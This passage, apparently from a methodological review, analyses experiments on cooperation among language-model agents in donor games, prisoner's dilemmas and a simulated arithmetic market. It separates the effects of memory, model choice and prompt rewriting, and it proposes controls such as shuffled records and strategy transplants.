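| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% | 52 points | 57% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% | 94 points | 94% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 73 points | 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0% | 100% | 100 points | 100% |
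| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 0% | 69% | 69 points | 69% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% | 98 points | 98% |
| Average | 6% | 86% | 80 points | 85% |

GPT-4o Mini has the second-smallest gain in points but ties for the second-largest share of the possible gain, so whether gossip affected it weakly or strongly depends on which measure is used.

Gemini's results illustrate how the three parts fit together. The average of all 16 cooperation rates is 46%. Gemini's own average over the two conditions is 34%, so its model effect is −12 points. A model with the average gain of 80 points would be 40 points above its own average with gossip and 40 below it without. Gemini would then have cooperated 74% of the time with gossip. It cooperated 60% of the time, so the interaction is −14 points.

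To compare the three parts across all eight models, we square each part for all 16 rates and add up the squares. The three totals together make up all of the variation in the rates, of which memory accounts for 90%, the model for 6% and the interaction for 4%.

Some of the interaction is probably noise. The largest difference between two gains, 48 points between Gemini and DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, is only about 2.2 times its standard error.

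### The same calculation in other games

The 90% is not a general measure of how much memory matters. The same eight models also played ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma and a donation game with a known last round, and the calculation gives very different answers there:

| Game | Memory | Model | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donation game, no last round | 90% | 6% | 4% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, no last round | 43% | 38% | 18% |
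| Donation game, known last round | 10% | 62% | 29% |

In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4o Mini cooperated 91% of the time without gossip, so gossip could hardly raise its rate, while DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner went from 0% without gossip to 100% with it. Differences between models account for most of the variation in the donation game with a known last round, where five of the eight models never gave, even with gossip, and GPT-4o Mini nearly always did.

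The last row depends on the published rate of 23% for GPT-4o Mini without gossip, which is probably a copying error. Memory's share cannot exceed 14%, whatever the correct rate is.

The shares also depend on which models the experimenter picks. Adding several models that give to everybody would raise the model's share without changing how any agent responds to gossip. Each model's gain is more useful to a designer because it does not depend on which other models were tested.

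### What each baseline leaves in

A gain measures only the difference between two conditions, so its meaning depends on what the experimenters removed for the baseline. The four main experiments removed different things:

| Experiment | What the baseline keeps | What the baseline removes |
|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Private notes and later rounds | The public log and the notice that the recipient will report |
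| Ren and colleagues | Descriptions of the agents, ordinary memory and a changing network of partners | Ratings and gossip |
| Tewolde and colleagues | A single round of the game | All records and all later rounds |
| Vallinder and Hughes | At least one step of the trace | At most two steps of the trace |

The first two experiments found similar gains, 80 points in ALIGN's donation game and 84 points in RepuNet's prisoner's dilemma. But RepuNet's agents used their ratings to choose partners, so its gain includes the benefit of avoiding defectors. ALIGN's software assigned partners, but its gain includes the effect of warning donors that others will read about them. Averaging the two numbers would not give a better estimate of either effect.

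Tewolde and colleagues' baseline removes the most, since it has neither later rounds nor records. Without later rounds, an agent has no reason to protect its record, and without records, it cannot tell a defector from a cooperator. A game with many rounds and changing partners, in which nobody sees any history, would separate these effects. If agents cooperated as little there as in a single round, the records would account for the whole gain in cooperation.

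The scores in that experiment also measure payoffs, which can move differently from cooperation. GPT-4o was the only one of the six models that often cooperated in a single round, about half the time in most of the games. The others exploited it, so it had the lowest baseline score:

| Model | Single round | First-order records | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.13 | 0.34 | 0.48 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 0.40 | 0.31 |
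| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.09 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.14 | 0.33 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.13 | 0.20 | 0.07 |

GPT-4o's score rose the most, but this does not show that records increased its cooperation more than that of the other models. Its score may have risen because its partners cooperated more, or because it stopped cooperating with defectors. In ALIGN and RepuNet, each group ran on copies of one model, whereas here a model's score also depended on the other models it met.

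Vallinder and Hughes have no condition without a record of past conduct, but the first round of each game comes close, because the donor has nothing to read. The first Claude strategy they print from generation 1 opens with a donation of 40%, and the corresponding one from generation 10 opens with 62%. A partner's record cannot have directly caused this difference, because none existed yet. The donor still knew that the next donor might see its gift, and that expectation could have influenced its opening donation. The rest of the difference must come from how the strategies changed between generations.

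### Why Claude's groups became more generous

Vallinder and Hughes offer three explanations for the rise in Claude's groups, two of which the data support only weakly. One is that Claude's agents may have started out more generous, which would raise later donations too because agents respond to what others give. The other is that their strategies may have been better at punishing free riders, so that generous agents were more likely to survive.

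Their third explanation is mutation bias, meaning that a model tends to rewrite inherited strategies in one direction whether or not selection favours that direction. Claude may have made the advice it read more generous, and GPT-4o less generous. The newcomers' donations in both models' best runs fit this explanation.

If generous agents survived because donors read the trace and rewarded them, the rise in generosity depended on memory. But if Claude rewrites every strategy to be a little more generous, its groups could have become more generous even with survivors chosen at random, and most of the rise would come from the model.

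### Selection and rewriting in the same generation

The rise from one generation to the next can be split into parts. Let z be the average share that a generation gives and s the average share that its survivors gave. In the next generation, let s′ be what the same survivors give and n what the newcomers give. Half the agents are survivors and half are newcomers, so the new average is (s′ + n)/2, and the change is

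(s − z) + (s′ − s) + (n − s′)/2.

The term s − z measures selection, because it is positive when the more generous agents survive. The term s′ − s measures how survivors change their giving when they meet different partners. The last term measures the difference between newcomers and survivors, which includes any mutation bias.

Suppose the agents in one generation give 50% on average, and those that survive give 52%. In the next generation the survivors still give 52% and the newcomers give 56%, so the average rises to 54%. Selection and rewriting each contribute 2 points. If the survivors gave 50% in both generations and the newcomers gave 58%, selection would contribute nothing, but a graph of average generosity would look the same.

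Vallinder and Hughes report how survivors differed from the agents that dropped out, but this covers only selection. The comparison between newcomers and survivors is harder to interpret because how much an agent gives depends on its partners. A newcomer that gives 56% may have a more generous strategy than the survivors, or it may have met more generous recipients. Survivors may also start giving more because the newcomers do, which would hide some of the effect of rewriting.

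The newcomers' prompts also described the game and its goal, stated that the advice came from the best-performing half, and included the survivors' scores. A newcomer could therefore make the advised strategy more generous because it reasoned that generosity would raise its score. Choosing survivors at random would remove selection, but newcomers could still reason this way.

### A market with a neutral condition

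*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, 2026) uses a control that separates selection from biased rewriting, and presents it as a response to this gap in the work of Vallinder and Hughes. Its agents solve arithmetic problems rather than play a donor game. Each population of 20 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 works for 25 rounds on problems such as multiplying pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting the results.

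The agents differ only in their system prompt, the instructions a model receives before each task. Each starts with 1,000 units of currency and earns 100 for any answer. In one market, a wrong answer costs 500 units, while in the other, wrong answers cost nothing but the agent pays 1 unit for every token it writes. An agent goes bankrupt when its balance falls below zero. To replace it, the software chooses one of the five most profitable agents and asks Claude to rewrite that agent's prompt "with variation".

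The neutral condition keeps the rewriting but removes payments and bankruptcies. After each round, the software removes two agents at random and replaces them with rewritten copies of randomly chosen agents. Success has no effect on which prompts survive, so any steady change would have to come from the way Claude rewrites them.

Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times:

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
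|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for wrong answers | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

Accuracy rose by 57 points in the market with fines, but it also rose by 29 points in the neutral condition, where nothing rewarded it, so selection does not explain the whole rise. The market with fines ended 27 points above the neutral populations, which is a better estimate of what selection added. In the market with token charges, accuracy fell by 27 points. Because accuracy rose in the neutral condition, selection's effect in that market was larger than the 27-point fall.

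The evidence for a bias in rewriting is suggestive but weak. The rise in accuracy in the neutral condition is not statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests (p = 0.117), though Pilgrim and colleagues say they cannot rule out some bias. The neutral populations also replaced agents more than two and a half times as often as the populations in the market with fines. If bias builds up with each rewrite, the neutral condition overstates how much rewriting contributed in that market.

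The differences between the conditions are clearer. After the same correction, final accuracy in both markets differed significantly from the neutral condition, and final token use was significantly lower in the market with token charges. Token use was higher in the market with fines, but not significantly different from neutral. Pilgrim and colleagues therefore attribute three of the four changes to selection.

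The agents' ancestry also shows the effect of selection. With token charges, all 20 final agents descended from a single founder in eight of the ten runs. This never happened in the neutral condition, where an average of 6.7 founders still had descendants at the end.

### How much of this applies to the donor game

The market study does not measure whether Claude rewrites strategies to be more generous. Its agents never meet, have no memory, receive no feedback and do not know how they are paid, so a better prompt earns more whatever the other agents do. In the donor game, by contrast, a strategy's success depends on the rest of the group. A generous strategy can do well if other agents reward generosity and badly if they don't, so selection might favour giving in one run and stinginess in another.

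The rewriting also differs between the two studies, because Pilgrim and colleagues gave Claude one prompt to rewrite and no information about the market. Vallinder and Hughes also used an older Claude model and compared it with two others. If mutation bias explains why Claude's groups became more generous and GPT-4o's did not, it must push the two models in opposite directions, which a study of only one model cannot test.

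Still, the study suggests that rewriting may change behaviour substantially even without selection, so a rise over generations in the donor game is not enough to show that a record is working. Selection can also change a trait that nobody rewarded. The token charges did not penalise wrong answers, but accuracy collapsed because it was strongly correlated with token use across all the agents (r = 0.82). In the same way, pressure to use fewer tokens could change how agents read records, though no experiment here tests that.

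### Shuffling the records

The effect of records would be clearer if experiments also shuffled the records, moved strategies from one model to another, and measured newcomers against a fixed population. A limited search found no donor-game study with language models that used any of these controls, though such studies may exist and some published experiments come close.

When records are shuffled, the software gives each donor a real trace that belongs to a different recipient. The prompts keep the same length and format, and the traces show the same overall level of generosity, but the donor learns nothing from them about the recipient it faces. If cooperation falls, information about that recipient mattered. If cooperation stays the same, donors may have been using the traces only as a sample of how generous the group is.

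However, average cooperation alone could be misleading. Suppose all 12 agents follow Claude's generation 1 strategy and give 40%, and one of them refuses once. With true records, the next donor gives that agent 27%, a loss of 13 percentage points. If the software assigns the six recipients' traces at random, the refusal is attached to the right agent one time in six, so the agent's expected loss is about 2 points. Donations across the group might hardly change at first, but refusing would be much safer. An experimenter should therefore also measure what a defector earns, and run the game for several generations to see whether selection starts to favour stingy agents.

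Liu and colleagues ran a test close to a shuffled-history control when they replaced old rounds with invented cooperation. However, their agents were remembering rounds with the same partner, and the invented rounds made the history more favourable, which shuffling would not do.

### Moving strategies between models

In a second kind of control, one model uses a strategy that another model wrote. For example, an experimenter could give Claude's generation 10 strategy to 12 GPT-4o agents. If the agents follow it exactly, they will give 62% in the first round, 81% in the second and 89% after that. If they give less, that would show that GPT-4o carries out the same strategy differently. If they match those numbers, the original gap between the two models came from the strategies they wrote.

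The reverse transplant, starting 12 Claude agents with GPT-4o's generation 10 strategy, under which everyone gives 6%, would be a good test of mutation bias. Because all the agents would follow the same rule, selection would have almost no effect in the first generation. If the six newcomers then wrote clearly more generous strategies, the change would have to come mainly from how Claude rewrites the advice.

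Numerical strategies are easy to transfer between models, but Gemini's are not, because another model might read a "moderate" donation as a different amount. Such a difference would also be informative about the effect of the model. Some studies already separate a strategy from the model that wrote it. Warnakulasuriya and colleagues had Llama agents follow strategies written by people, and Willis and colleagues translated strategies into code before running them. Neither study exchanged strategies between models to compare how the models played them.

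### Holding the other agents fixed

Vallinder and Hughes propose testing for mutation bias with a fixed background population. The newcomers and the survivors who advised them would each play against the same set of partners, whose behaviour never changes. Any difference in giving would then come from their strategies rather than their partners.

The printed strategies show how this would work. Suppose every background agent gives 60% each time, and a test agent has just made its opening donation. Its next donation would be:

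| Strategy | Next donation |
|---|---|
| Claude, generation 1 | 60% |
| Claude, generation 10 | 79% |
| GPT-4o, generation 1 | 30% |
| GPT-4o, generation 10 | 13% |

With identical partners, Claude's strategy gives 19 points more after ten generations, and GPT-4o's gives 17 points less. These four strategies are only examples, and comparing generations 1 and 10 still combines the effects of selection and rewriting. To isolate the effect of rewriting, an experimenter would compare each newcomer with its own six advisers, in every generation and for every model.

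The test also has to vary the background partners. Two strategies may give the same amount to generous partners and very different amounts to stingy ones, so the test should include at least one group of each kind. Jung and colleagues used fixed partners in this way to compare models, and Lin and colleagues placed a single learner in a fixed population, but neither study tested inherited strategies.

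### Rewording the prompts

All of these comparisons could still depend on the wording of the prompts. Zhu and colleagues ran their models at temperature 0, which makes a model choose its most likely output, and repeated each game with five random seeds. The standard errors therefore reflect differences between seeds, such as who met whom, but not the effect of different wording. Yet removing one passage about equilibria moved Gemini's and Kimi's cooperation rates by about 30 points in opposite directions, more than many of the differences between models.

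Ren and colleagues cite RepuNet's success in three scenarios with similar prompts as evidence that it is robust to wording. But the task changed along with the words, so the comparison does not show what rewording alone would do. To test this, an experimenter would write several wordings of each prompt, keeping the game and its payoffs the same, and run every model on every wording, with and without the record. A difference between two models would count as a model effect only if it were clearly larger than the differences between wordings.

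Tests that reword the prompt should also vary what it tells the agent about its own motives. ALIGN describes every agent as self-interested, which may be why six of the eight models never gave without gossip. With a neutral description, more models might give to strangers whose past conduct they have no record of. The measured effect of memory would then be smaller, even if gossip were just as useful.

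### What a fuller experiment would cost

The most informative next experiment would combine two of these changes in the original donor game. It would run the game with and without traces, and would keep either the richest agents or a random half as survivors. An experimenter could then measure how much generosity rises from rewriting alone, how much the trace adds, and whether selection raises generosity only when donors can read a record.

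At the prices Vallinder and Hughes report, running each of their three models once costs $17.20 in total, so twenty runs per model in each of the four conditions would cost about $1,400. Their own experiment used five runs per model, which would be too few to compare four conditions.
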